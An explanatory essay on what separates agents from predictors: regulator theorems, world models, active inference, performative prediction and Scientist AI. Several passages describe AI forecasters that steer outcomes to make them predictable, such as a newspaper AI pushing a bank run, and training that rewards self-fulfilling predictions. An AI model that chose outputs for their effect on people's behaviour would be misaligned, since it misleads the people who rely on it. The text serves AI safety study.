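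The strongest candidate for what makes a system an agent is that it evaluates its own results and uses the evaluation to choose and revise what it does. A person who feels too hot can try the window, a fan or a swim, and can tell from the same discomfort whether each one worked, while the sweat glands have no alternative to try. Yin objects that Wiener drew the organism as a device that merely receives an error signal from its surroundings, when the comparison takes place inside the organism. The result of that comparison must also be able to change which means the organism uses, because the brain makes an internal comparison even when it controls sweating.

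A feedback signal doesn't obviously have to be felt. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, a fall in D can favour one action over another without any assumption that the agent feels it. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio describes a patient he calls Elliot, who lost part of his frontal lobes to a tumour and its removal. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but showed almost no emotion, and at work he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of documents. He still pursued goals, starting businesses and marrying again, usually with bad results, but he had become much worse at choosing among them. The damage may have affected more than his feelings, so it isn't certain that their loss caused these difficulties.

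## Does control require prediction, and is action a form of prediction?

The planning controller predicts what each amount of heat would do to the room, while a thermostat only multiplies an error by a fixed number. Both control the temperature, so control apparently doesn't require prediction. Roger Conant and Ross Ashby argued otherwise in 1970, and people still cite their theorem as proof that every good controller contains a model of what it controls. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has gone further and proposed that action is a way of making predictions come true. If he is right, a passive predictor and an agent may be more alike than they seem.

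### The good regulator theorem

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) consider a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. They call regulation successful when the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy, a measure of how varied they are. Entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

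Suppose half of all nights are mild and half are cold, and a heater has a low and a high setting. Low heat on a mild night and high heat on a cold night both give 20 degrees. The wrong setting gives 25 degrees on a mild night and 15 on a cold one. If a regulator chooses the setting by coin toss, the temperature is 20 degrees half the time, 25 a quarter of the time, and 15 a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the regulator matches the heat to the night, the temperature is always 20 degrees and its entropy is zero.

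Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. If a regulator sometimes uses low heat and sometimes high heat on cold nights, with different results, it could make its outcomes less varied by shifting towards whichever result is more common overall, so it isn't one of the best regulators. If both settings give the same result, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which has one response for each state, a model of the system.

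This is a weak sense of "model". A list of settings for mild and cold nights doesn't forecast anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that it need not even distinguish the nights. If low heat gave 20 degrees in any weather, a heater stuck on low would be a perfect regulator, and its one response would count as a model of the weather. The word "every" in Conant and Ashby's title is also too strong because, as they acknowledge, the theorem allows for equally good regulators that vary their responses needlessly. Entropy measures only how constant the outcome is, so by this measure a heater that kept the room at exactly 35 degrees would be as successful as one that kept it at 20, whatever temperature anyone wanted.

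Conant and Ashby considered thermostats poor regulators because a device that responds to errors has to let an error happen first, so some variation always remains. They contrasted this with a cow in a stream of icy air. The cow's skin senses the cold and its body starts making extra heat early, so its brain temperature rises without falling first.

A heater could do something similar with a thermometer outdoors. The earlier room loses a tenth of its difference from the outside temperature at each step, so the heater could supply a tenth of the difference between 20 degrees and the outside temperature. The room would then stay at 20 whatever the weather, which the thermostat with k = 0.4 can't achieve. But somebody has to know that the fraction is a tenth. If a window stays open and the room loses heat twice as fast, then when it is 5 degrees outside, the room with the outdoor thermometer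 falls to 12.5 degrees, while the thermostat holds its room at 15. Feedback partly compensates for conditions that the controller's design doesn't account for.

### What a thermostat could believe

In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a different sense of "model" to prove a result that covers many more systems. They describe an agent and its environment as two connected machines. At each step the agent's state determines its action, the environment changes and gives the agent a sensor reading, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer decides which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the conditions stay good forever.

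Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's states as beliefs about its environment. These beliefs change with the evidence as a careful reasoner's would, and the agent's actions make sense given those beliefs.

For example, a thermostat might switch its heater off when the reading reaches 24 degrees and on when it reaches 20. The room warms by a degree per step when the heater is on and cools by a degree when it is off, so if it starts in this range, it stays there. The theorem's recipe assigns each state of the thermostat the temperatures that can occur with it, so "on" means that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" means that it is between 21 and 24. When the heater is on, a reasoner who knew that the room was between 20 and 23 degrees would expect it to be between 21 and 24 a step later, and after a reading of 24 would know that it was exactly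 24. The thermostat switches off at that reading, and its "belief" is now only that the room is between 21 and 24. This belief is true but less precise than it could be, which Virgo and colleagues permit because they allow a reasoner to forget what it doesn't need.

An observer can therefore credit this thermostat with two beliefs. The same theorem lets an observer credit a doorstop with one belief, which never changes because a doorstop has only one state. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should start by building a model. The theorem doesn't show that a thermostat predicts anything. Every successful regulator allows such an interpretation, so allowing one is weak evidence of agency.

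### What a capable agent must have learned

Stronger conclusions require an agent that can do more than keep one condition within limits. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) examines what an agent must have learned if it still decides well when its environment changes and it knows what changed.

An outsider can learn the chance of rain by watching the choices of an agent that always decides well. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of trouble and getting wet is 4, so the umbrella is worth taking if the chance of rain is above 25 per cent. The agent knows that a machine will make it rain with probability q and will otherwise leave the weather alone. If the agent starts taking the umbrella when q passes 1/16, the natural chance of rain must be 20 per cent, because 1/16 + 15/16 × 0.2 = 0.25. If the agent also ignores a barometer after someone has moved the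 needle by hand, the outsider can infer that the needle doesn't cause the rain.

Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all problems of this type, if an agent decides perfectly under a large enough range of changes, its choices reveal the causal structure of everything that affects its success. The choices of an agent that decides nearly perfectly reveal an approximation of that structure. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

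The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended, but it doesn't yet cover feedback loops, including thermostats. It does cover forecasting, so a weather office that stayed accurate under enough changes would also have learned a causal model. Having a causal model therefore doesn't distinguish an agent from a passive predictor.

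Richens, Abel and colleagues studied agents that do change their environment. They conclude that a sufficiently general agent must have learned a "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings of this term, from video generators to learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

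Their agent can receive many different goals, including sequences such as going to the kitchen and then to the charger. Suppose a robot pushes at a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of tries. It is offered two goals for the next ten tries, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times, and its first move shows which goal it has chosen. "More than 6" has a probability of about 65 per cent, while "at most 7" has a probability of about 62 per cent. A robot that always chooses the more likely goal will therefore switch from "more than r" to "at most r" when r rises from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees the switch can infer that the door opens on between 65 and 74 per cent of tries. Longer sequences of tries give a narrower range.

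In general, the error in an estimate recovered in this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

P is the true probability, n is the largest number of steps in the goals, and δ measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate. If P is 0.5 and n is 101, the method estimates P to within about 0.07 from a perfect agent, and to within 0.1 from an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best possible one. In a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered fairly accurate estimates even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose partly at random, although random choices make the recovered model less exact.

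None of this implies that a thermostat has a world model. Richens and colleagues also prove that when a goal depends only on an agent's next action, the agent can choose perfectly without revealing anything about these probabilities. It needs to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to work. A thermostat is much closer to this agent than to the robot. It responds to the present error, and it can't follow an instruction to warm the room to 22 degrees and then let it cool to 18 before dawn. Its success is therefore not evidence that it contains a world model, though it might still contain one.

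The theorem also leaves open whether a capable agent uses its model to plan. It shows only that the agent's choices contain the information in that model, and an enormous table of responses would contain it too. Simple control, then, doesn't require prediction. Flexible control requires knowledge that would be enough for prediction, but a passive predictor can have the same knowledge without controlling anything.

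### Changing the belief or changing the world

Friston's theory of active inference connects prediction and control more closely. In this theory, the brain has a generative model, which predicts the inputs the brain will receive. When the inputs differ from the predictions, the brain can either revise the model or act to bring the inputs closer to the predictions. In a room at 17 degrees, someone who expected 20 could lower their expectation or turn on the heater.

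The theory expresses this with a quantity called free energy, which Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, define as follows:

F = −log P(o) + KL[Q(s) || P(s | o)]

Here, o is what the system senses, P is its generative model, and Q is its current belief about s, the hidden state of the world. The first term is surprise, which is large when the sensation is improbable under the model. The second term measures how far Q is from the belief the evidence supports, and is zero when the two match.

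Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of someone under a shower that is too hot. Suppose the bather's model gives comfortable water a probability of 99 per cent and scalding water 1 per cent. Burning pain has a probability of 0.9 in scalding water and 0.001 in comfortable water. When the pain starts, free energy is about 6.8 (using natural logarithms). If the bather infers from the pain that the water is probably scalding, the divergence between the bather's beliefs and the model's posterior vanishes, and free energy falls to 4.6. Further inference can't reduce it, because the pain is still improbable under the model. Turning the tap replaces the pain with a sensation that has a probability of 99 per cent under the model, and free energy drops to about 0.01.

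The bather could also have changed the model. Someone who was scalded in half their showers might learn to give scalding water a probability of 50 per cent, and the surprise of the pain would then be only 0.8. The predictions would be accurate, but they wouldn't prevent burns. Active inference therefore needs some expectations that experience doesn't revise, such as a body temperature of about 37 degrees. Bruineberg compares a brain that works this way to a crooked scientist, because it is committed to the theory that it is alive and changes any evidence that doesn't fit.

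### Expectations that experience doesn't revise

A prediction that no evidence can change is probably not a prediction. Suppose an animal has found nothing to eat for days. According to active inference, it keeps searching because it still "expects" to be fed. A forecaster given the same evidence would have lowered its forecast by now. The animal's expectation serves as a reference value, and the prediction error as an error signal.

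The mathematics supports this objection. The cost function for the room is (20 − T)². If an expectation gives each temperature a probability proportional to e to the power of −(20 − T)², then the surprise, −log P(T), equals the cost plus a constant. A system that minimises this cost will therefore behave identically to one that minimises this surprise. Most ordinary cost functions can be translated into expectations in the same way.

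Defenders of active inference can reasonably treat the goal of keeping a stable body temperature as a prediction. A living person's temperature is close to 37 degrees nearly all the time, so the expectation is accurate as well as useful. But many goals usually go unmet. Someone who has had forty job applications rejected may want the next job and correctly predict that they won't get it. Active inference could give this person a hopeful expectation that drives the application and a realistic one for answering questions about their chances, but the hopeful expectation would then be a goal under another name.

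Bruineberg accepts much of this. An agent that only learned the statistics of its surroundings wouldn't act well, because it needs an optimistic model in which it is thriving. Evolution can supply the expectation of a body temperature of 37 degrees. But bodily needs don't explain why an academic skips dinner to finish a paper, and Bruineberg thinks people acquire many other expectations from parents, teachers and the practices they take part in. So the earlier question about external cost functions still applies to active inference, because if an engineer sets a machine's expectations, someone can ask whose they are.

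### The dark room

If people only wanted to avoid prediction errors, they could sit in a dark, silent room where nothing unexpected happens. People don't live this way, and defenders of active inference have offered several explanations.

One is that the room soon stops being predictable for the person inside it. Vance (2017), in *Action Prevents Error*, describes the proposal that the brain can't revise its predictions about certain bodily states, such as blood sugar. Someone who stays in the room gets hungry and can remove the error only by leaving to eat. Vance finds this plausible for blood sugar but not for most goals, which people revise constantly as they act. The proposal also doesn't explain why anyone would leave a dark room with a full refrigerator.

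Another explanation is that the brain reduces error over the long run. Exploring a cave or going to a party full of strangers produces many surprises now, but may prevent worse ones later. This makes sense for a young animal that will have to look after itself, but is less convincing for an old man who takes up mountaineering, since he could avoid surprises on mountains by staying at home.

In the version Beni and Friston describe, a system that plans also weighs what it expects to learn. It chooses the course of action for which expected surprise minus expected information gain is lowest. Suppose staying in the room has an expected surprise of 0.5 and teaches the system nothing, while going out has an expected surprise of 1 and an expected information gain of 0.8. Staying scores 0.5 and going out scores 0.2, so the system goes out. This explains exploration better than the other replies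 do, but it does so by giving the system a reason to seek information even when that means more surprise.

These replies save the theory, but they also show how much it depends on which expectations an animal has. A theorist can say that a hermit expects solitude and a mountaineer expects adventure, and so explain both. Without an independent way to find out what each one expects, the theory does little to predict who will stay in the room.

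### Does action cancel error or prevent it?

Active inference is easier to test as a theory of how the nervous system moves the body. According to Friston and his colleagues, a person reaches for a cup by predicting the sensations of an arm that is already reaching. Neurons in the spinal cord compare this prediction with signals from the muscles. The two differ because the arm is still at rest, and reflexes move the arm until the error is gone. In this theory, the brain sends no separate commands to the muscles.

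Vance asks why the brain doesn't correct the false prediction instead, since the arm isn't moving. The usual answer is that the brain temporarily gives more weight to the prediction than to the senses. But a person reaching for something also has to track where the arm really is to correct its path. The same nerve pathways would have to predict both where the arm should be and where it actually is, and Vance doubts they could.

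Vance also cites studies of patients who have lost the sense of position and movement in their limbs. Their spinal neurons would have no signal to compare with the prediction, so the error would be as large as the prediction and the muscles would receive very different instructions. Yet one patient, reaching with his eyes closed, was as accurate as healthy people when he moved fast, though much less accurate at slow and natural speeds. We would expect this pattern if the brain sends commands directly and uses feedback to correct them, because a fast movement leaves little time for correction.

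The evidence comes from a handful of people, but it counts against the claim that predictions serve as commands. A defender could say the patient's brain had learned to send different predictions. However, Vance knows of no evidence that such patients go through a period of relearning, and notes that another patient could still drive his old car but couldn't learn to drive a new one.

Vance proposes instead that action prevents error. The brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of it to predict what the person will feel. If the arm moves as intended, the prediction comes true and no error arises. This view keeps the idea that the mind minimises prediction error, but it seems to leave the choice of action unexplained. Keeping the arm still would have prevented error just as well, because the brain would have predicted stillness, so something else has to explain why the person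 reached for the cup.

### Planning back from the goal

Beni and Friston accept that a thermostat's negative feedback is a simple kind of goal-directedness, but they reserve agency for systems whose generative models have temporal depth. Such a model covers the later consequences of different actions, so the system can compare possible futures before it acts. A goal in the full sense is then an intended future state, which may never come about. On this view, "you and I can have ‘goals’, but the weather cannot".

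A system of this kind can plan by assuming that it reaches its intended state and inferring which action would have led there. Suppose a traveller intends to be at the station by nine. Her probability of arriving on time is 0.9 by bus and 0.3 on foot. If she starts with no preference between them and assumes that she arrives on time, Bayes's rule gives the bus a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, so she takes the bus. A detective who saw her at the station at nine could use the same calculation to work out how she got there. The traveller does the calculation before she has arrived, and uses the result to choose how to travel.

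A thermostat lacks temporal depth because it responds only to the present error. A bacterium following sugar probably lacks it too, since nothing suggests that it compares possible futures. The planning controller has temporal depth even with its sensor unplugged, because it does compare possible futures. People who think bacteria are agents will find this criterion too strict. It will also seem too generous to people who think agents must look after themselves, because it counts the controller.

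However, a system can look ahead without having a goal. A weather office forecasts the next ten days, but Beni and Friston can exclude it because its model doesn't cover the effects of its own actions. The traffic service that publishes a 15-minute delay is a harder case because its model does cover the effects of its forecasts. To have a goal for the traffic, it would also need something like a fixed expectation of a clear road.

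### Which side gives way

If active inference is right, predictors and agents both reduce prediction error, but they can still differ in what they change when a prediction fails. For example, a weather office revises its forecast, while a bather adjusts the water. People often do both. Bruineberg imagines a bather with shampoo in their eyes who touches the wall to find out where they are and then reaches for the tap. We can therefore still distinguish predictors from agents by how they use an expectation, though a single system can combine both uses.

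An expectation works as a goal if evidence against it leads the system to act on the world instead of revising the expectation. Failing to revise it isn't enough. A weather office that stopped updating its model would keep making the same mistakes, but it wouldn't act to make the weather match its forecasts.

By this test, the thermostat belongs with the bather, because its dial stays at 20 however long the room stays at 17. Active inference therefore explains how a system that predicts can also pursue goals if evolution, upbringing or an engineer has fixed some of its expectations, but it doesn't explain how goals could arise from prediction alone.

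The test is harder to apply when a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. If the traffic service raises its published delay from 10 minutes to 15, the same act revises its prediction and redirects drivers.

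## When does a predictor whose outputs affect the world begin to steer it?

To tell whether the traffic service is correcting a forecast or managing the traffic, we have to look at how it produces its forecasts. Two forecasters can have the same cost function and the same influence on an event, yet only one of them may steer it.

### One loop and one cost function

Suppose that every Monday a website publishes the chance p that a town's petrol stations will run dry that week. Drivers who see a high number fill their tanks early, so the forecast affects the actual chance, q:

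q = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the site publishes a shortage probability p of 0, the stations still run dry in 20 per cent of weeks, and if it publishes 1, they run dry in 80 per cent. The owner scores the forecasts by squared error, which is (1 − p)² in a week with a shortage and p² in a week without one.

The owner publishes the same forecast for many weeks, counts the shortages, and then publishes their frequency as the next forecast. A forecast of 0.9 produces a shortage frequency of 0.74. Publishing 0.74 produces a frequency of 0.644, and further rounds give about 0.586 and 0.552. The forecast settles at 0.5, which is accurate because publishing it causes the stations to run dry in half of all weeks. Its expected loss is 0.25.

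A second site uses a program that knows the formula for q. Before publishing anything, it works out the expected cost of every possible forecast:

expected cost = (p − q)² + q(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.2p(1 − p)

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misstating the chance. The term q(1 − q) is the penalty that remains even when the forecast is accurate, and it is largest when q is 0.5. The total is highest at p = 0.5, where the first site settled, and lowest at p = 0 and p = 1, where it is 0.2. The program therefore publishes 0 or 1, although the true chances are then 0.2 and 0.8. Compared with publishing 0.5, this adds 0.04 to the first term but takes 0.09 off the second, because the weeks become easier to predict.

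The sites differ in whether the process that selects a forecast accounts for the forecast's effect on the outcome. For example, when the forecast is p = 0.6, the true chance is 0.56. A process that treats 0.56 as fixed will lower the forecast to reduce the loss, while one that lets the chance change with the forecast will raise the forecast.

The second site steers towards predictable weeks. It doesn't favour weeks with petrol over weeks without it, since 0 and 1 get the same score. By Larry Wright's criterion, the site has a goal, because it publishes an extreme number for what that number tends to bring about. The first site is a passive predictor, but it still does harm. Its honest forecast causes shortages in half of all weeks, compared with a fifth if it had falsely published 0.

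### Stable and optimal forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*, define the two results in general terms. Let C(a, b) be the expected loss of a forecast b when the world has responded to a published forecast a. A forecast p is performatively stable if no b makes C(p, b) lower than C(p, p). It is performatively optimal if no b makes C(b, b) lower than C(p, p). In the petrol example, 0.5 is stable, and 0 and 1 are optimal.

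Refitting doesn't always reach a stable forecast. When the traffic service published p minutes, the actual delay was 30 − p, so a service that starts at 10 and always publishes the last delay it observed will alternate between 10 and 20 forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges if changing the model has a small enough effect on the data and the loss function has a suitable shape. They also study a procedure that moves only part of the way towards the refitted model at each step. If the traffic service moves halfway from 10 towards 20, it reaches 15 in one step and stays there.

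They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the influence is weak enough. Petrol buyers respond too strongly for this result to apply. If each point added to the forecast *p* adds *a* points to the true chance, the expected loss contains the term (1 − 2*a*)*p*², so the loss curve has a peak instead of a valley when *a* is above 0.5. Refitting still converges as long as *a* is below 1, but it can converge to the peak. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes another example in which methods for finding stable models converge to the worst model.

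Researchers disagree about which kind of forecast is desirable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* treats stability as a trap. If a school predicts that a student will do badly in an exam, the student may stop studying, and the result will appear to confirm the prediction. Perdomo (2025) observes that the data a stable predictor produces can't refute it and asks whether such a predictor is valuable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often predict an illness to prevent it, so they hope the prediction turns out to be wrong.

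These are good reasons for a person to consider a forecast's effects, but not for choosing those effects by accuracy score. A performatively optimal petrol forecast could cause shortages in 80 per cent of weeks, because the score rewards only predictability.

### Why honest scoring fails

People have long used scoring rules to encourage honest forecasts. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. Squared error is strictly proper because, if an event has probability q, the expected squared error is lowest when the forecast p equals q. This proof assumes that the forecast doesn't change q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that a 1956 paper by McCarthy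 stated it explicitly.

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) drop the assumption that forecasts don't affect outcomes. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster expects once the forecast is public. They prove that under every strictly proper scoring rule, a dishonest forecast can score better than the only honest one. They also show that if the function describing how forecasts affect outcomes is drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1.

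This happens because a slightly dishonest forecast adds less to the expected penalty than shifting the outcome takes away. Suppose fewer drivers read the site, so that q = 0.24 + 0.2p and the honest forecast is 0.3. Publishing 0.29 makes the true chance 0.298. Being off by 0.008 adds only 0.00006 to the expected penalty, but the event is now more predictable, which lowers the penalty by 0.0008. The expected penalty is lowest with a forecast of about 0.23, which makes the true chance about 0.29.

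Logarithmic scoring, another standard rule, imposes an unlimited penalty for giving an event a zero chance if it then happens. This stops the original petrol site from publishing 0 per cent, but the site still scores best with an inaccurate forecast. It does best by publishing about 17 per cent when the true chance is about 30 per cent, or about 83 per cent when the true chance is about 70 per cent.

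Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate once published. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the relationship they chose between the forecast and the chance of a run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would each be accurate. A newspaper that keeps refitting its forecast will drift to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. Whether the bank survives may then depend on the first number the newspaper happened to print. The newspaper influences the outcome without steering it, because nothing has selected that outcome. If the AI instead picks the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, taking its own influence into account, it publishes 1. The chance of a run becomes 94.6 per cent and the expected squared error is 0.054, compared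 with 0.09 for an accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9. The AI would make a run very likely, although nobody designed it to favour runs, because a nearly certain run is easy to predict.

A better scoring rule can help when there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues show how to bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to honest, but the rule has to attach very uneven stakes to different forecasts. An expert might gain millions for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds, but only a few cents when it is near a half. They also prove that no proper scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also constructs rules that remove the incentive to manipulate, in a two-outcome model with audits.

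Another approach is to make the forecast conditional. The petrol site could publish the chance of a shortage if sales rise by 10 per cent and the chance if they rise by 50 per cent. If the forecast affects shortages only through sales, neither chance depends on what the site publishes. But the site can still affect how much sales rise, and it will score better if they rise by whichever amount makes shortages easier to predict.

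Oesterheld and colleagues recommend changing the selection process instead. The new process chooses a forecast while treating the outcome's probability as fixed, observes what happens, and repeats. It tends towards an honest forecast without comparing the worlds that different forecasts would produce. The first petrol site did this by refitting. Prediction markets approximate this process when each trader has little influence on the price.

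### The Predict-O-Matic

AI safety researchers had argued over the same problem in less mathematical terms. In 2019, Abram Demski published a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", about a company whose machine can predict almost anything. Its staff argue about whether the machine will produce self-fulfilling prophecies. One view is that the machine has no reason to manipulate anybody because it only minimises prediction error. The reply is that making the world more predictable also reduces prediction error.

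A better defence of the machine is that its learning algorithm only moves each prediction towards what happened. Like the first petrol site, it may settle on a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it doesn't search for one. The story then compares the inside of the machine to a prediction market, which raises a harder worry. Someone who bets that a politician will die can win by hiring an assassin. Similarly, a learning process that strengthens whichever parts of a machine predicted correctly may strengthen parts that caused their own predictions to come true.

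Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, focuses on when the outcome becomes fixed. In its first stage of training, a language model guesses the next word of a text that somebody has already written. The guess can't change the word, so training can't reward the model for changing it. Byrnes calls this "postdiction". He has also argued that brains learn this way. For example, someone who opens a box expecting a book and finds a screwdriver corrects a belief about something already in front of them.

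The argument is strong for existing text, because training can't reward a predictor for influencing an outcome that was fixed before it made its guess. It is weaker for forecasts that people act on. When the petrol site's owner refits the forecast on Sunday, the week's shortages are already fixed, but they weren't when Monday's forecast was made, and that forecast helped to cause them. Training could therefore still reward the forecast for its effects.

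### Steering that nobody programmed

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which learning processes lead a predictor to steer the world. A learner has an incentive to change its own data whenever that would improve its score. They call the incentive hidden if the learner would act on it no more often than chance, however much it trained.

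In one test, a program predicts two numbers in each round. Both vary randomly around zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But if the guess for one number is above 0.5, the other number will be exactly zero in the next round. The high guess adds about 0.25 to the current squared error but reduces the error in the next round. Ordinary training, which adjusts each guess to reduce the current error, almost never led programs to use this trick.

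Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the programs often ended up making the high guess. The measure of error was the same as before, and each program still learned only from its present error. But programs that happened to guess high had easier numbers to predict, so they were more likely to survive and be copied.

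A company with sites that forecast petrol shortages in two towns could produce the same result without any machine learning. Suppose one site always publishes 0 and the other always publishes 0.5. After a few years their average squared errors will be close to 0.2 and 0.25, and the company adopts the first site's policy in both towns. The company has then selected a forecast for its effect on shortages, even though neither site calculated that effect and perhaps nobody at the company knows it exists.

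A second test used a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the program half a point now and adds a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the programs to count only the present reward, so they should have learned never to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced cooperation, even when it compared the programs after every round. Q-learning, the method that taught the cleaning robot to dock, also produced cooperation, with γ set to 0 and no population. In three runs out of five, the program went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

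Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation explains the Q-learning result. If a program mostly repeats its moves and cooperates in this round, it usually cooperated in the last one too. The extra point comes from that earlier move, but it tends to coincide with cooperation in the present round, so the program's estimates of the value of cooperating rise. If this explanation is right, a learner set to ignore the future may still give its outputs credit for their later effects.

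They also simulated a news service in which showing an article makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike the top story tend to leave. Population-based training made the service's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and drove some kinds of reader away faster. Some change was built into the simulation whatever the training method, so only the additional change is evidence of steering. To prevent steering, the researchers moved each program between copies of its environment, so that any manipulation would benefit a different program. This worked well in the two small tests but not in the news service.

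### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s that advanced AI could remain a tool. Gwern Branwen quotes his argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to follow or ignore. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but the tool then displays the result, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to trick its user, since displaying a result isn't an attempt to maximise anything.

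Both petrol sites are tools by this test, because each one only displays a number. The second site still misleads drivers, because it chooses that number by calculating how they will react. Karnofsky's argument therefore also requires that the program not choose what to display based on how people will respond. A route planner can meet this condition and still have a large influence. Branwen points out that many drivers follow its directions, and that planning the best route for each driver separately can make traffic worse for everyone.

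Branwen's main argument is that tools will lose to agents. One reason is economic, since people want results rather than good advice about how to get them, and a person who has to approve each step slows everything down. If human approval takes half the time of a financial trade, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to think. An agent can always refrain from acting, so given enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

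The economic argument doesn't show that a useful predictor has to steer, though it may be right about what people will buy. The argument about intelligence conflates choosing what to observe with choosing how to change the world. An image classifier that chooses which part of a photograph to examine changes what it learns but not the scene photographed. Choosing an experiment is closer to steering, because an experiment changes the world. Even then, a program that picks the experiment expected to be most informative differs from one that picks the experiment whose result will be easiest to predict.

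### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a powerful predictor that isn't an agent. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use those theories to give the probability that a statement is true. They think dangerous agency requires intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goal-directedness. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and would output only probabilities.

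They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. They argue that a classifier trained with the logarithmic score therefore has no goal, whereas one that gives twice as much weight to one category does. This holds when the outcomes are fixed, but when forecasts affect outcomes, the same score can reward predictable weeks, as it did for the petrol site, even though it gives shortages and full tanks equal weight. A neutral score is therefore not enough to rule out such a preference, and the proposal depends on how the training works.

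In the design proposed by Bengio and colleagues, training uses a fixed set of data and gets no feedback from the world. The system keeps no memory between questions, so it can't pursue a plan across them. Each question should also have only one correct answer, because a choice between equally correct answers would leave room to influence events. The bank run violates this condition, since any of three different forecasts would come true if the system gave it. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem, and suggest asking the system what would happen if its answer had no effect.

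Predicting what would happen if nobody saw the forecast restores a single answer, but that answer is less useful to drivers and harder to check. Suppose petrol stations would run dry in 30 per cent of weeks without a forecast, and a site that publishes this figure raises the chance to 38 per cent. The figure is correct for a week without a forecast, but drivers want to know about the week they will actually have. The site's owner can check the figure against actual shortages only by publishing nothing in some weeks.

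Later work puts more weight on the training process. Bengio and colleagues (2026) require consequence-invariance for their disinterested predictor, which means that the effects of a released answer may not influence the predictor's training or the selection of later predictors. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, illustrates the danger of a predictor making its own predictions come true with the example of a footballer on Brazil's team who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. Training that never rewards a prediction for such effects gives the predictor no incentive to learn this strategy.

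The 2026 design also treats each internet sentence in its training data as a record that somebody wrote it, not as a truth or an example to imitate. A threat or a boast is then evidence about its author. Bengio and colleagues hope this will stop the predictor from picking up human goals along with human knowledge.

A program around the predictor decides whether to release an answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would. It then estimates how likely releasing that figure is to cause harm, compared with releasing nothing. If that second estimate is 30 per cent, the program withholds the answer.

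The complete system therefore selects its outputs for their effects. If its designers listed petrol shortages as a harm, it would withhold any forecast likely to cause enough of them, and so steer towards full tanks. Bengio and colleagues accept this because the preference would be in code that people can read and change. The second petrol site's preference for predictable weeks isn't written down anywhere, and the site's owner could easily miss it.

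### Objections to Scientist AI

The mathematical argument for safety covers only harms that require many coordinated errors. To cause a disaster while appearing accurate, a predictor would have to give many wrong answers that fit together. Very few possible predictors do this, so Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that training is unlikely to produce one by accident. But a predictor can manipulate petrol sales by repeating one wrong number every Monday. To prevent simpler steering like this, the design has to rely on consequence-invariance.

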